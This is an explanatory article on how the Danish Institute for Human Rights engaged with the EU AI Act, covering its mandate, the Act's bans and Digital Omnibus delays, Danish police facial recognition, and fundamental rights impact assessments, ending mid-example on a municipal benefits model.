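# The Danish Institute for Human Rights and the EU AI Act

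## The institute, the AI Act and how the institute took part

The Danish Institute for Human Rights (Institut for Menneskerettigheder) is Denmark's national human rights institution, an independent public body that the Danish parliament set up by law to promote and protect human rights. Since 2020 it has commented on the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets common EU rules for AI systems. The institute has addressed Danish and EU authorities in its own name. It also belongs to the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI), which has issued joint texts on the Act. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its requirements for AI in sensitive areas such as welfare, hiring and policing apply only from December 2027.

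### The institute's mandate

The UN's Paris Principles set the standard for national human rights institutions. Statistics Denmark's *Target 16.a* lists independence, a broad mandate in statute and the right to report publicly among the requirements. The Danish institute holds A status, the grade for full compliance. It began in 1987 as the Danish Centre for Human Rights and took its present name in 2002, according to *Danish Institute for Human Rights*, a profile by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. It then spent ten years in a joint institution with the Danish Institute for International Studies. The two separated on 1 January 2013, according to the institute's *Acts and bylaws*.

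The institute's legal basis is the Danish Parliament's *Lov om Institut for Menneskerettigheder* (2012). Under this act, the institute monitors human rights in Denmark, does research, and advises parliament, the government, other public authorities and private parties. It must base its work on the civil liberties in the Danish constitution and on international human rights law, including the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The act also makes it responsible for promoting equal treatment regardless of gender, race or ethnic origin, which includes helping victims of discrimination to have their complaints heard and publishing its own studies and recommendations.

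The institute can publish an analysis, answer a public consultation or write to a minister, but it cannot pass rules, order a municipality to switch off a system or fine a company. Authorities may disregard its advice.

The institute's independence rests mainly on the fact that ministers appoint none of its board members. Six members come from the Council for Human Rights, whose make-up must reflect civil society organisations in the field. University rectors choose another six, and the staff elect one. The Human Rights Council of Greenland has been able to appoint a member since 2013. The board hires the director, and only a new law can close the institute. The institute still has some ties to the state. It is partly funded by an annual state grant, it may sign multi-year contracts with public authorities, and the foreign minister approves its bylaws.

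### What the AI Act regulates

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the harm they can do. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, distinguishes four levels of risk:

- Unacceptable risk. The Act bans nine practices, among them social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases.
- High risk. These systems are lawful only if they meet a set of requirements.
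- Limited risk. People must learn that they are dealing with AI, for instance when they talk to a chatbot or see a deepfake.
- Minimal or no risk. The Act places no restrictions on these systems.

Most of the Act's detail concerns high-risk systems, and a system can fall into this category in two ways. Annex I lists EU product laws, and an AI system that works as a safety component in a product covered by those laws can count as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring credit, deciding on access to public benefits and recognising people at a distance. Annex III matters most to the institute because it covers much of what public authorities do to individuals.

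Under Article 6(3), a system with a use listed in Annex III is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The company that supplies the system assesses this itself and must document the assessment and register the system in an EU database. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile individuals.

Duties under the Act depend on a party's role. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses one in a professional capacity. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls them developers and users. If a municipality buys software that ranks benefit claims for inspection, the software company is the provider and the municipality is the deployer. If the municipality builds the system itself, it is both. Providers have heavier duties, including risk management,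 data quality and a conformity assessment before sale. The person whose claim is ranked is neither provider nor deployer, and what that person can do under the Act became one of the institute's main concerns.

### From the 2021 proposal to the Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the regulation in April 2021. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, and the European Parliament then had to agree on a single text. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, and the Parliament followed in June 2023. Their negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions start to apply in stages over three years.

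The EU later changed those dates. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation to amend and delay parts of the Act. The Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council approved it on 29 June. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before the requirements for Annex III systems would have begun to apply.

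| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Rules for general-purpose AI models; national authorities | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Requirements for high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk products in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ninth ban, on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | Not in the 2024 text | 2 December 2026 |

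The legislators gave two reasons for the delay. The technical standards that providers need to show compliance were late, and so were the national authorities that should supervise them. They argued that keeping the August 2026 date would have raised costs without justification. They also wrote that the amendments were not meant to lower the protection of fundamental rights. That may be true of the content of most requirements, but people assessed by an Annex III system will wait sixteen months longer for those requirements to apply. The postponed requirements include the fundamental rights impact assessment that certain deployers must carry out before first use. The provisions on complaints and on access to documentation for fundamental rights authorities kept the general date of 2 August 2026.

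A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements start to apply has to meet them only if its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply in any case, but not until 2 August 2030. A Danish municipality that starts using a high-risk profiling model in the autumn of 2027 could therefore run it unchanged for almost three years before it has to meet the requirements. Danish administrative law and data protection law apply to the municipality throughout, and the institute had begun with those laws.

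### The White Paper reply and the profiling studies

In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI, a policy document that laid the groundwork for the 2021 proposal, and invited comments. The institute's first contribution was a one-page letter dated 25 April, *European Commission Stakeholder Consultation on Artificial Intelligence White Paper* (Akhtar, 2020). Marya Akhtar, a senior legal adviser at the institute, welcomed the White Paper as an important step towards a fundamental rights approach and called the subject a priority. She made no demands, so nothing in the proposal can be traced to one. She also announced that the institute was studying the use of AI in Danish public administration, with attention to privacy and data protection, discrimination, and the rule of law in how authorities exercise their powers.

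Akhtar expected to finish the study in 2020, but the report, of more than 130 pages, came out in October 2021, after the Commission had made its proposal. *Når algoritmer sagsbehandler* ("When algorithms process cases") (Akhtar, Thomsen and colleagues, 2021) examines profiling models, which use data about a citizen to estimate something about that person, such as a risk or a need. The report covers only administrative decisions but includes the stage before a case exists, when a model may help determine whether an authority opens one. It follows four Danish cases throughout.

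They started from an imbalance in the Danish debate. Politicians had talked about the benefits of AI and about ethical principles, but only sporadically about citizens' rights. Denmark's Innovation Fund had forecast that AI could make the country 35 billion kroner richer a year, and a first round of public-sector pilot projects had been put forward for 67 million kroner in grants. The authors also wrote that developers did not necessarily know the legal principles of public administration, that lawyers struggled to understand the models, and that the politicians and managers who made the decisions could find both difficult.

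The institute issued four short notes with the report, under the same main title. In the note on clear rules, it stated that Denmark had no clear framework for how authorities decide on and use profiling models. In the note on transparency, it stated that nobody had an overall picture of which authorities used AI, and called this a problem for legal protection, separate from the risk that a model becomes a "black box" nobody can follow. The note on data describes a tension between using more data, which typically improves a model's decisions, and the requirement that each piece of information about a citizen be correct and necessary. The note on discrimination starts from the state's duty to ensure that no citizen is discriminated against, which also applies when an algorithm is used in the decision.

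Much of what Akhtar and colleagues recommended would fit into one document, a set of guidelines from the Ministry of Justice, drawn up with the Danish Data Protection Agency (Datatilsynet) and the Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen). The guidelines should require an AI impact assessment early in the decision to use a model and at intervals afterwards. At a minimum, an authority would have to set out:

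- its legal basis and reasons for using the model, whether the model suits the task, and what the alternatives are;
- the risks of unlawful decisions, excessive or incorrect data and discrimination, with the measures against them;
- whether the model meets the demands of transparency;
- how supervision and control will work.

The requirement would cover models that only support a caseworker as well as models that decide alone. The report uses this distinction throughout, but with some caution, because a caseworker who sees a score may rely on it too heavily, and a tool meant to support the decision then ends up steering it. The report therefore recommends that the guidelines address this bias, secure the citizen a real hearing before the decision, and make clear that an authority's duty to give reasons always includes the model's assessment of the person. It also recommends periodic retraining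 on new data, or models that give older data less weight.

Other recommendations needed legislation. Authorities should have an express legal basis for fully automated decisions by profiling models, and should make such decisions only where the rules rest on unambiguous criteria. Citizens should be told which information about them a model uses, and the public should be able to find out how a model was trained, how well it performs and who supervises it. The report called for a public register of every profiling model that authorities use on citizens, including the impact assessments or extracts from them. It also proposed closer cooperation between supervisory and appeal bodies, and an obligation to send the assessments to an authority, to be chosen with the coming EU regulation in mind. The chapter on discrimination has no recommendations because the report treats nearly all the others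 as protection against it.

The institute stood by these proposals to Danish politicians once the EU negotiations were under way. Its *Mere fokus på menneskeretten i den kommende AI-forordning* (2023) ("More focus on human rights in the upcoming AI regulation") said that its earlier recommendations would remain relevant after the Act's adoption, and repeated the call for guidelines. The 2021 report had proposed including impact assessments in guidelines, but the institute's December 2023 analysis of the digital welfare state recommended making them a statutory obligation, with public results.

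### Two channels

One way the institute has taken part is through its own papers and letters, which have addressed both EU legislators and the Danish government. The January 2023 analysis makes five recommendations. Two are for the European Parliament and the Council, which were still negotiating, and three are for the Danish government and its ministries, on matters that the regulation would leave to Denmark. The timing was better for influencing the Parliament than the Council, which had adopted its position the month before. By then, the institute had also published a 2020 paper on facial recognition in crime-fighting and criticised the Commission's proposal in the Danish news outlet Altinget.

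The second channel is ENNHRI, a network of national human rights institutions from across Europe. In its 2023 Common Position, ENNHRI welcomed the upcoming adoption of the Act, called the Act ambitious and set out how to improve its protection of fundamental rights. In November 2023, a month before the final deal, ENNHRI issued a joint statement with Equinet. A statement on fundamental rights impact assessments followed in 2025.

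The institute belongs to ENNHRI as Denmark's human rights institution and to Equinet as an equality body. We cannot tell from membership alone who drafted a common text or pressed for a particular sentence in it. We therefore treat a demand in the Common Position as ENNHRI's, and as the institute's too only where the institute has made it in its own name.

In order of date, the documents are:

| Date | Issued by | Document |
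|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | The institute | Akhtar's reply on the White Paper |
| 2020 | The institute | Paper on facial recognition in crime-fighting |
| October 2021 | The institute | Report by Akhtar and colleagues, with four notes |
| Between April 2021 and January 2023 | The institute | Criticism of the Commission's proposal in Altinget |
| January 2023 | The institute | Analysis of the draft AI Act |
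| 2023 | ENNHRI | Common Position on the AI Act |
| November 2023 | ENNHRI and Equinet | Joint statement on the AI Act |
| December 2023 | The institute | Analysis of the digital welfare state |
| 2025 | ENNHRI | Statement on fundamental rights impact assessments |

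## Banned practices and biometric surveillance

Article 5 of the AI Act bans practices that it considers an unacceptable risk. Documentation or human oversight cannot make them lawful, and a breach carries the Act's highest fines. The institute's main demand on Article 5 concerned how the list of bans could be changed, while ENNHRI and Equinet focused on its contents. Several of the bans do not bind the Danish police, so the institute also asked for national rules on facial recognition.

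### A ban list that can grow

Under its 2021 draft, the Commission could extend the list of high-risk uses by delegated act, but it could not change the bans this way. A delegated act is a rule the Commission adopts under powers given to it by the Parliament and the Council. The Danish government described the conditions for extending the list in *Notat til Folketingets Europaudvalg* (2022), a memo to the Danish parliament's European Affairs Committee. A new use had to fall within one of the eight areas already on the list and pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission would consider how far the harm could reach, whether people depended on the system's result and how easily someone could reverse that result.

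In its January 2023 analysis, the Danish Institute for Human Rights called this difference a problem. It argued that an algorithm with a hidden bias may look low-risk when a provider offers it and prove high-risk once an authority applies it to people. This is a reason to keep the high-risk list open, and the institute thought it also applied to the bans, because some systems may prove so harmful in use that they ought to be illegal. It recommended a provision that would allow new technologies to be added to the ban list on a continuing basis. It did not specify who should add them, though its comparison with the high-risk list suggests that it meant the Commission.

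The obvious objection concerns legal certainty, since a company has to withdraw a product that becomes illegal, whereas a product that becomes high-risk only has to meet new requirements. Danish business groups had raised related worries when the government consulted them on the draft in 2021, although they were not replying to the institute. The draft set fines of up to 30 million euros or 6 percent of worldwide turnover for breaking a ban, and Dansk Industri argued that such large fines required clear criteria. IT-Branchen, the IT trade association, wanted a clear mandate and consultation with experts before anyone extended even the high-risk list. Dansk Erhverv, the chamber of commerce, thought Article 5 was already broad enough to block good uses of the technology.

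Letting the Commission update the bans also raises a constitutional objection. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, legislators can delegate only changes to the non-essential parts of a law. Whether a technology should be legal looks like an essential question, and one for elected legislators to settle in public. The institute made a good case that the bans would need updating, but it did not show that the Commission should do it.

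The final Act lets the Commission add high-risk uses by delegated act, but a new ban requires new legislation. Under Article 112, the Commission must still assess every year whether the list of bans needs amending and report to the Parliament and the Council, so the list gets the regular attention that the institute wanted.

The Digital Omnibus on AI was the first test of this arrangement, and it added the ninth ban, on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, called the ban on "nudification" apps a key part of the Parliament's mandate. The ban took effect just over a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus. That is fast for EU legislation, but legislators could add the ban to a bill they were already considering.

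The recitals to the new ban, in the Council of the European Union's *Forslag til Europa-Parlamentets og Rådets forordning om ændring af forordning (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), come close to the institute's reasoning. They refer to developments in technology and society since 2024, including the widespread use of such systems. There is no evidence that the legislators took the idea from the institute. The ban also covers general image generators not designed for this purpose, if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable safeguards. The text also supports the other side of the argument, because the legislators had to settle what counts as consent, how to treat medical images and cartoons, and how much a provider must do to prevent misuse, and a delegated act would have been a poor place to decide these questions.

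### What ENNHRI and Equinet asked for

In November 2023, EU negotiators were discussing exemptions from the bans. In their joint statement, Equinet and ENNHRI objected to exemptions for using biometric data to sort people into groups, read their emotions or monitor them live in public places. They also asked for a separate ban on predictive policing, the use of data to forecast who will break the law or where. A shorter version, Equinet's *Ensuring strong equality and fundamental rights safeguards in the political agreement*, contains the general demand to prohibit every use that poses unacceptable risks to people and their fundamental rights. The joint statement makes no demands about identifying people later from recordings or about AI that forecasts migration.

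The two networks based their objection on Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires any limit on a right to have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, be necessary and proportionate, and serve a genuine public interest or protect the rights of others. They argued that the exemptions were neither necessary nor proportionate, because there was no compelling evidence that these uses of biometrics helped to protect public order or national security. For evidence of harm, they cited the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights and equality and human rights bodies in the Netherlands and France.

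This puts the burden of proof on governments, which is reasonable when the measure scans everyone in a public square. It is less convincing for a narrow exception, such as a search for an abducted child, where a modest chance of success might justify a short intrusion. The statement does not go through the exceptions one by one.

The governments based their case on such narrow exceptions. According to the 2022 memo, the draft would let police use live identification for strictly necessary purposes such as finding victims of crime, including children, and preventing terrorist attacks. Police would need prior permission from a judge or an independent authority, and each member state could allow all, some or none of the exceptions. The Danish government of the time held that only certain, strictly limited situations could justify facial recognition. On this view, the law does not need to ban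 the technology in all cases, because a judge can decide whether each use is necessary.

The networks were responding to a proposal to put the ban on predictive policing inside the ban on social scoring, which would have limited it to interventions that followed from a fully automated prediction. They argued that this would miss most of the harm. Officers who check a prediction tend to trust it (automation bias), so a discriminatory prediction can pass human review and lead to over-policing of the same groups. The networks also wanted the ban to cover administrative offences. They said the rights at stake were the presumption of innocence, the right to a fair trial, the right to an effective remedy and non-discrimination.

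The Act as adopted meets these demands only in part:

| Practice | Joint statement, 2023 | AI Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition in public | Objects to exemptions | Ban on police use, except to find certain victims and missing persons, prevent serious imminent threats or terrorist attacks, and locate suspects in listed serious crimes |
| Emotion recognition | Objects to exemptions | Ban only at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
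| Biometric categorisation | Objects to exemptions | Ban on inferring race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation; some labelling of data remains lawful |
| Predictive policing | Separate ban, including administrative offences | Separate ban, but only on predicting a person's risk of crime solely from profiling or personality traits |
| Later identification from recordings | No demand | Lawful as a high-risk use, with conditions |
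| Migration forecasting | No demand | Neither a banned nor a high-risk use |

The result comes closest to the demand on predictive policing, which is subject to a separate ban. The word "solely" refers to the basis of the prediction, so a human check does not in itself make a banned system lawful. But the ban does not cover tools that support an officer's assessment if it is already based on objective facts linked to a crime. It also does not cover forecasts about places, which can also lead to more patrols in the same communities. The ban cannot have originated with the networks, because the Parliament's lead committees had included predictive policing in the list of banned practices in their April 2022 draft.

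### The Danish opt-out

Protocol 22 to the EU treaties exempts Denmark from EU law on justice and home affairs. Most of the AI Act is internal market law and binds Denmark like every other member state. But some of its provisions regulate how police and criminal justice authorities process personal data, and the exemption covers these.

Danish sources differ on the scope of the opt-out. The government's 2022 memo on the draft Act applied it only to the rules on live biometric identification. In January 2023, the institute wrote that the Act's rules on police use of AI, including facial recognition, would not apply in Denmark, but that Denmark could adopt equivalent rules itself. Christensen and Lentz (2025), legal scholars at Aalborg University, wrote in *Politiets brug af ansigtsgenkendelse* that the Act does not apply to the Danish police.

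Recital 41 of the final Act gives a more exact answer. The provisions that do not bind Denmark are:

- the ban on live remote biometric identification by police, with the conditions attached to its exceptions;
- the ban on predicting a person's risk of crime, as far as it concerns the use of such systems;
- the ban on biometric categorisation, as far as it concerns police cooperation and judicial cooperation in criminal matters;
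- the requirement in Article 26(10) that police obtain authorisation to identify a suspect from recordings.

The institute was therefore right about facial recognition, the subject of its recommendation, but its general statement was too broad. The ban on building face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or camera footage still applies to the Danish police. Most of the requirements for high-risk systems, including those for police tools, will also apply to them from December 2027. The exemption for crime prediction covers only the use of such systems, so a company still may not sell them in Denmark.

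### Danish police and facial recognition

The institute had written about facial recognition before the Commission proposed the AI Act. *Ansigtsgenkendelse og bekæmpelse af kriminalitet* ("Facial recognition and the fight against crime") is dated December 2019, though the institute later cited it as a 2020 paper. At the time, the Danish police used the technology only to check travellers' identity at Copenhagen Airport, a use the institute distinguished from fighting crime. Neither the EU Court of Justice nor the European Court of Human Rights had yet ruled on facial recognition.

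The paper recommended that police not use facial recognition to fight crime until its consequences for human rights were clear and there was a plan for dealing with them. It also recommended that police not use the technology to collect or process biometric data about people who were not under suspicion. In practice, this second recommendation would rule out live scanning of a crowd, because the software has to process every passing face to find a suspect's.

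The institute was partly concerned about what happens to the data afterwards. The Danish police had an analysis platform, POL-INTEL, that could combine large amounts of information about people, potentially to predict crime as well as to investigate it. Police might also use data collected for a serious case in a minor one. At a demonstration, facial recognition could reveal the political views of everyone present, and fear of this might keep people at home. The paper also mentioned criticism that the technology misidentified women and people of non-Western appearance in particular.

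In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Glukhin v. Russia* that Russia had violated a man's right to private life. He had protested alone with a banner in the Moscow metro, and police used facial recognition to identify him and then to find and arrest him. He was fined. The court required detailed rules on the use of facial recognition and strong safeguards against abuse, especially for live use. Russian law did not limit the situations in which the technology could be used, the purposes it could be used for or the people it could be used on. The judgment matters in Denmark because the opt-out does not affect the European Convention on Human Rights.

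With that judgment to build on, the institute moved from asking the police to wait to setting out what a law should contain. Its *Politiets brug af ansigtsgenkendelse i det offentlige rum* (2024) ("Police use of facial recognition in public spaces") appeared that February, after the government had indicated that it saw no need to involve parliament in every use. The institute recommended:

- a clear and precise legal basis in the laws on the police and on court procedure;
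- use in public places only where strictly necessary and in proportion to the seriousness of the crime;
- a court order, normally in advance, together with effective supervision and a right to complain.

Denmark's existing Law Enforcement Act, which implements an EU directive on police data that does bind Denmark, lets police process biometric data to identify someone only when this is strictly necessary. The institute argued that this general condition leaves open which crimes justify a search, whom the police may search for and how long they may keep the data. *Ansigtsgenkendelsesteknologi*, from the legal think tank Justitia, also found the existing legal basis too broad and unclear for both live and later identification.

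Justice minister Peter Hummelgaard replied to the institute's analysis in March 2024, in the Ministry of Justice's *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 101 (Alm. del)* (2024), an answer to a parliamentary committee. He thought authorities should use facial recognition when the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, without compromising fundamental rights. The government had no plans to adjust the legal framework because authorities made very limited use of the technology. He did not discuss the three recommendations individually. When the committee asked again, the ministry's *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 164 (Alm. del)* (2024), dated 14 June, referred to earlier answers.

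The argument that police made only limited use of facial recognition soon weakened. On 21 June the ministry announced that a trial of the technology to identify victims of child sexual abuse would become permanent. In August, Hummelgaard and the national police chief announced that police would also use it against gang violence spreading from Sweden, according to Biometric Update's *Denmark police deploy facial recognition to fight Swedish gang violence*. On 5 September the ministry approved its use in investigations of serious violent crime, such as murder, aggravated assault and rape. Ritzau's *Danish police granted facial recognition use* reported that four other parties supported the government and that the approval excluded real-time use. One of the four was the Green Left, whose member Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen had put the institute's recommendations to the minister.

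Christensen and Lentz concluded in 2025 that only political decisions governed the two new uses. These decisions left it very unclear which types of case qualified and which databases the police could search. Like the institute, Christensen and Lentz called for a clear basis in law.

The Danish Data Protection Agency came to a similar view on one point in November 2025, without referring to the institute, when it reviewed a pilot project at the Copenhagen police. In *Politiets brug af ansigtsgenkendelse til retshåndhævende formål*, a letter to the National Police, the agency described the project's impact assessment as generally thorough. But the approval covered serious violent crime and "similar offences", and the police had drawn up an open-ended list of what those might include, such as arson, child abduction and harassment of public officials. They wanted room for new crimes and unusually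 dangerous methods. The agency answered that there must be no doubt about when police may use facial recognition, and urged that the offences be specified, preferably by law.

The letter was advisory, and the pilot remained controversial mainly for its legal basis rather than live surveillance. In December 2025, Biometric Update's *Denmark announces increased budget for policing including facial recognition* reported that Hummelgaard had again stressed the pilot did not use live recognition.

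### An example: one suspect, two searches

Suppose that police suspect a man of murder and expect him to pass through a railway station. They connect the station's cameras to a facial recognition system that holds his photograph. The system finds a match, but the officers lose him in the crowd. The next day they search the recordings to see where he went.

In Sweden, where Article 5 applies in full, the live search can be lawful. Murder is one of the listed crimes, and the Act lets member states permit such searches by national law, which Sweden did from 1 July 2026. Under the new law, the police need a permit from a prosecutor or a court, though in urgent cases they can start without one if they apply within 24 hours (Riksdag, *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*). The AI Act also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment and registration of the system in an EU database.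 It forbids the police from making a decision that has adverse legal effects on the man based only on the match.

The next day's search falls under Article 26(10), which requires the police to request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. The exception for the first identification of a potential suspect does not apply because the police already know whom they are looking for. Article 26(10) is one of the postponed high-risk requirements, so it applies only from December 2027. Until then, the search depends on Swedish law and the EU directive on police data.

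Under the Danish rules at the end of 2025, the police could not carry out the live search, because the September 2024 approval excluded real-time use. In this respect Danish practice was stricter than the AI Act. But the exclusion came from a political agreement, not from Article 5 or a specific Danish statute. A later government could drop it without breaching the AI Act, though it would still have to comply with the Law Enforcement Act and the *Glukhin* judgment.

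The Danish approval would cover the search of the recordings, since murder is one of its examples. The search would have to be strictly necessary, but the authorisation requirement in Article 26(10) does not bind Denmark, even after December 2027. Under the institute's 2024 proposal, the police would normally need a court order first. The institute also wanted the law to state which groups of people the police may identify and what degree of suspicion is required, which would matter to anyone the suspect met at the station.

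## Fundamental rights impact assessments

In a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), an organisation works out whose rights an AI system may affect, what could go wrong for those people and what it will do about it, before it starts using the system. Article 27 of the AI Act makes this compulsory for certain deployers of high-risk systems. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include this duty; the Parliament added it in its 2023 position. The institute had already recommended impact assessments to Danish authorities in its 2021 report on profiling models.

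### What Article 27 requires

Public bodies must make a fundamental rights impact assessment for every high-risk use of AI in Annex III except critical infrastructure. The same applies to private companies that provide public services, such as a private hospital that uses AI to prioritise patients. Banks must also make an assessment if they use AI for credit scoring, as must insurers if they use it to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. An ordinary company that uses AI to sort job applications does not have to make one, although its system is high-risk.

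The assessment must describe:

- the work process in which the deployer will use the system;
- how long and how often the deployer will use it;
- the categories of people and groups that the use is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them, in light of the provider's information about the system;
- how human oversight will work;
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint arrangements.

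The deployer must finish the assessment before first using the system and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. It does not need the authority's approval. If it later considers that any of the six items has changed, it must update the information. Public authorities must also enter a summary in the EU database of high-risk systems. According to *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, a learning module from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, banks and insurers have no duty to publish anything, and entries on policing, migration and border control go into a non-public part of the database.

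Two older kinds of assessment overlap with the FRIA:

| Assessment | Who makes it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9 of the AI Act) | The provider | Foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from the system's intended use and likely misuse |
| Data protection impact assessment (Article 35 of the GDPR) | Whoever decides why and how to process the personal data | High-risk processing of personal data |
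| FRIA (Article 27 of the AI Act) | Certain deployers | Risks to all fundamental rights in the deployer's own setting |

A provider can test a model's error rate, but it does not know how busy a municipality's caseworkers are or what happens to a family whose claim they put on hold. The line between the FRIA and the data protection assessment is less clear. The GDPR refers to people's rights and freedoms in general, so an assessment under it could also deal with discrimination. According to *Practical fundamental rights impact assessments*, however, guidance has in practice concentrated on data protection and is less developed for other rights. Article 27 lets a deployer build on its data protection assessment where it overlaps with the FRIA.

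### The 2023 demands and the cost objection

ENNHRI's Common Position went much further than the law now does. It called for providers and deployers of all AI systems to assess the impact on fundamental rights, with a light version for systems that are not high-risk. A short check of this kind could catch a system wrongly classified as harmless, but it would also have required paperwork for every simple system, such as a spam filter.

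In November 2023, when the negotiations were nearly over, Equinet and ENNHRI called on negotiators to adopt the Parliament's proposal, which made deployers responsible for the assessments. They compared AI with ordinary products, which have injured people in use even when the manufacturer had identified the safety risks during development. They wanted deployers to repeat the assessment throughout the system's life and to get feedback from equality bodies, human rights institutions and civil society.

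The networks were also responding to a proposed compromise that would have exempted private companies, on the ground that the planned Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive would already require them to look into their effects on human rights. The networks answered that the directive would require less information, and that private companies were as much a source of AI discrimination as public bodies.

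The concern about duplication was reasonable. A bank might have to examine the same credit model under data protection law, company law and the AI Act. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, which combines the data protection and fundamental rights assessments in one form, is 64 pages long. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the high-risk rules as a whole are overregulation and that the Digital Omnibus postponed the problem without fixing it.

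The final text reduces the burden of FRIAs by exempting most private companies and by letting deployers rely on earlier assessments in similar cases, including the provider's. Reusing assessments could save small municipalities a lot of work, but a municipality that copies its neighbour's assessment may miss the local circumstances that are the reason for making a FRIA.

The law is weaker than the networks wanted on their other points. Recital 96 encourages deployers to involve affected groups but does not require it. The Act sets no fixed interval for repeating the assessment, and the deployer judges when an update is due.

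### Who decides that a system is high-risk

The FRIA applies only to high-risk systems, so a provider that classifies its product as not high-risk also relieves its customers of the duty to carry one out. Under the Commission's original proposal, every system with a use listed in Annex III was high-risk. During the negotiations, the legislators worked on what became the Article 6(3) exemption, which providers apply to their own systems.

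Equinet and ENNHRI urged them to return to the original approach. They argued that providers lack the necessary knowledge of fundamental rights and would have an incentive to play down the risks to avoid scrutiny. They also cited the Parliament's own Legal Service, which had found the exemption at odds with the Act's stated purpose.

The exemption stayed, but the legislators narrowed it. To qualify, a system must carry out a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect patterns or deviations in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepare for a later assessment. The last condition is the easiest to abuse, because almost any score that a caseworker sees before deciding could pass for preparation. Systems that profile people do not qualify, which closes much of this gap and rules out the kind of model that the institute had studied in Danish public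 administration. Authorities can also reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) still wanted the Commission and national authorities to monitor how providers use the exemption, and the Commission to revise the rules if necessary.

Equinet and ENNHRI raised a similar objection about general-purpose models, the large models that other companies build into their own products. The negotiators planned independent vetting and risk mitigation only for the models with the highest impact. The networks wanted both for all general-purpose models, with fundamental rights expertise among the testers and input from affected people. The Act kept the division, requiring only providers whose models pose a systemic risk to evaluate them and reduce the risks. It presumes such a risk when training used more than 10^25 computing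 operations. All providers of general-purpose models have documentation duties, with some relief for open-source models. The Act does not require independent vetting of any model before release, though the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate one.

### ENNHRI's recommendations of 2025

Article 27 requires the Commission's AI Office to draw up a template questionnaire for the assessment. Before it did so, ENNHRI sent the Commission ten recommendations. Most of them concern matters that the Act leaves open:

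| ENNHRI's recommendation | Position in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Consult the public on the template | No duty to do so |
| Publish guidance alongside it | No specific duty in Article 27 |
| Include people with fundamental rights expertise | No such requirement in Article 27 |
| Make prevention the main purpose, and ask whether AI is needed | Not among the six items |
| Assess against human rights standards | Article 27 names no method or benchmark |
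| Fit the FRIA to other EU rules and international standards | The FRIA complements the data protection assessment |
| Ensure transparency and effective remedies | Public authorities register a summary; complaint arrangements are among the six items |
| Cover harm to groups and to society | Article 27 mentions groups, but not society as a whole |
| Involve stakeholders throughout | Recital 96 encourages it |
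| Repeat the assessment over the system's life | The deployer updates it when it considers an item out of date |

The fourth recommendation would change the assessment most. A deployer can fill in all six items of Article 27 after signing the contract, without ever asking whether it should have bought the system. ENNHRI wanted the template to include "zero questions" from HUDERIA, a Council of Europe method for assessing AI, such as whether the system is the most suitable solution, whether the deployer considered alternatives without automation, and what would happen if it did nothing. ENNHRI cited Rotterdam, where an assessment concluded that the city should not use a fraud detection system because of doubts about whether it could be transparent and lawful enough.

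ENNHRI also recommended ranking risks by severity before likelihood, following the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be put right. A very severe harm should still have priority even if it is unlikely.

ENNHRI based its case for publishing the assessments on the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 of the EU Charter, arguing that people cannot challenge a decision if they lack the information to do so. It said deployers should therefore publish the fullest possible version of the assessment in a public register, and authorities should interpret exceptions for trade secrets and national security narrowly.

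ENNHRI referred the Commission to the stakeholder guidance in the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *Human rights impact assessment of digital activities* for practical advice on involving affected people. This shows that the network used the institute's work, but not who drafted the statement.

### The five phases, with an example

In December 2025 the institute and ECNL published *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written mainly for public authorities. They warned against reducing the FRIA to a checklist and wanted it to inform the decision to deploy instead of justifying that decision afterwards. AlgorithmWatch, a civil society organisation, and the researcher Michele Loi contributed extensively to the guide's questionnaire. The guide has five phases, though the fifth, consultation, runs alongside the other four.

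Suppose that a municipality pays benefits to 10,000 people, and a company offers it a model that flags claims for checks. The model profiles the claimants, so the exemption in Article 6(3) is not available. (The example assumes that selecting claims for checks falls under the entry in Annex III on granting, reducing and reclaiming benefits.)

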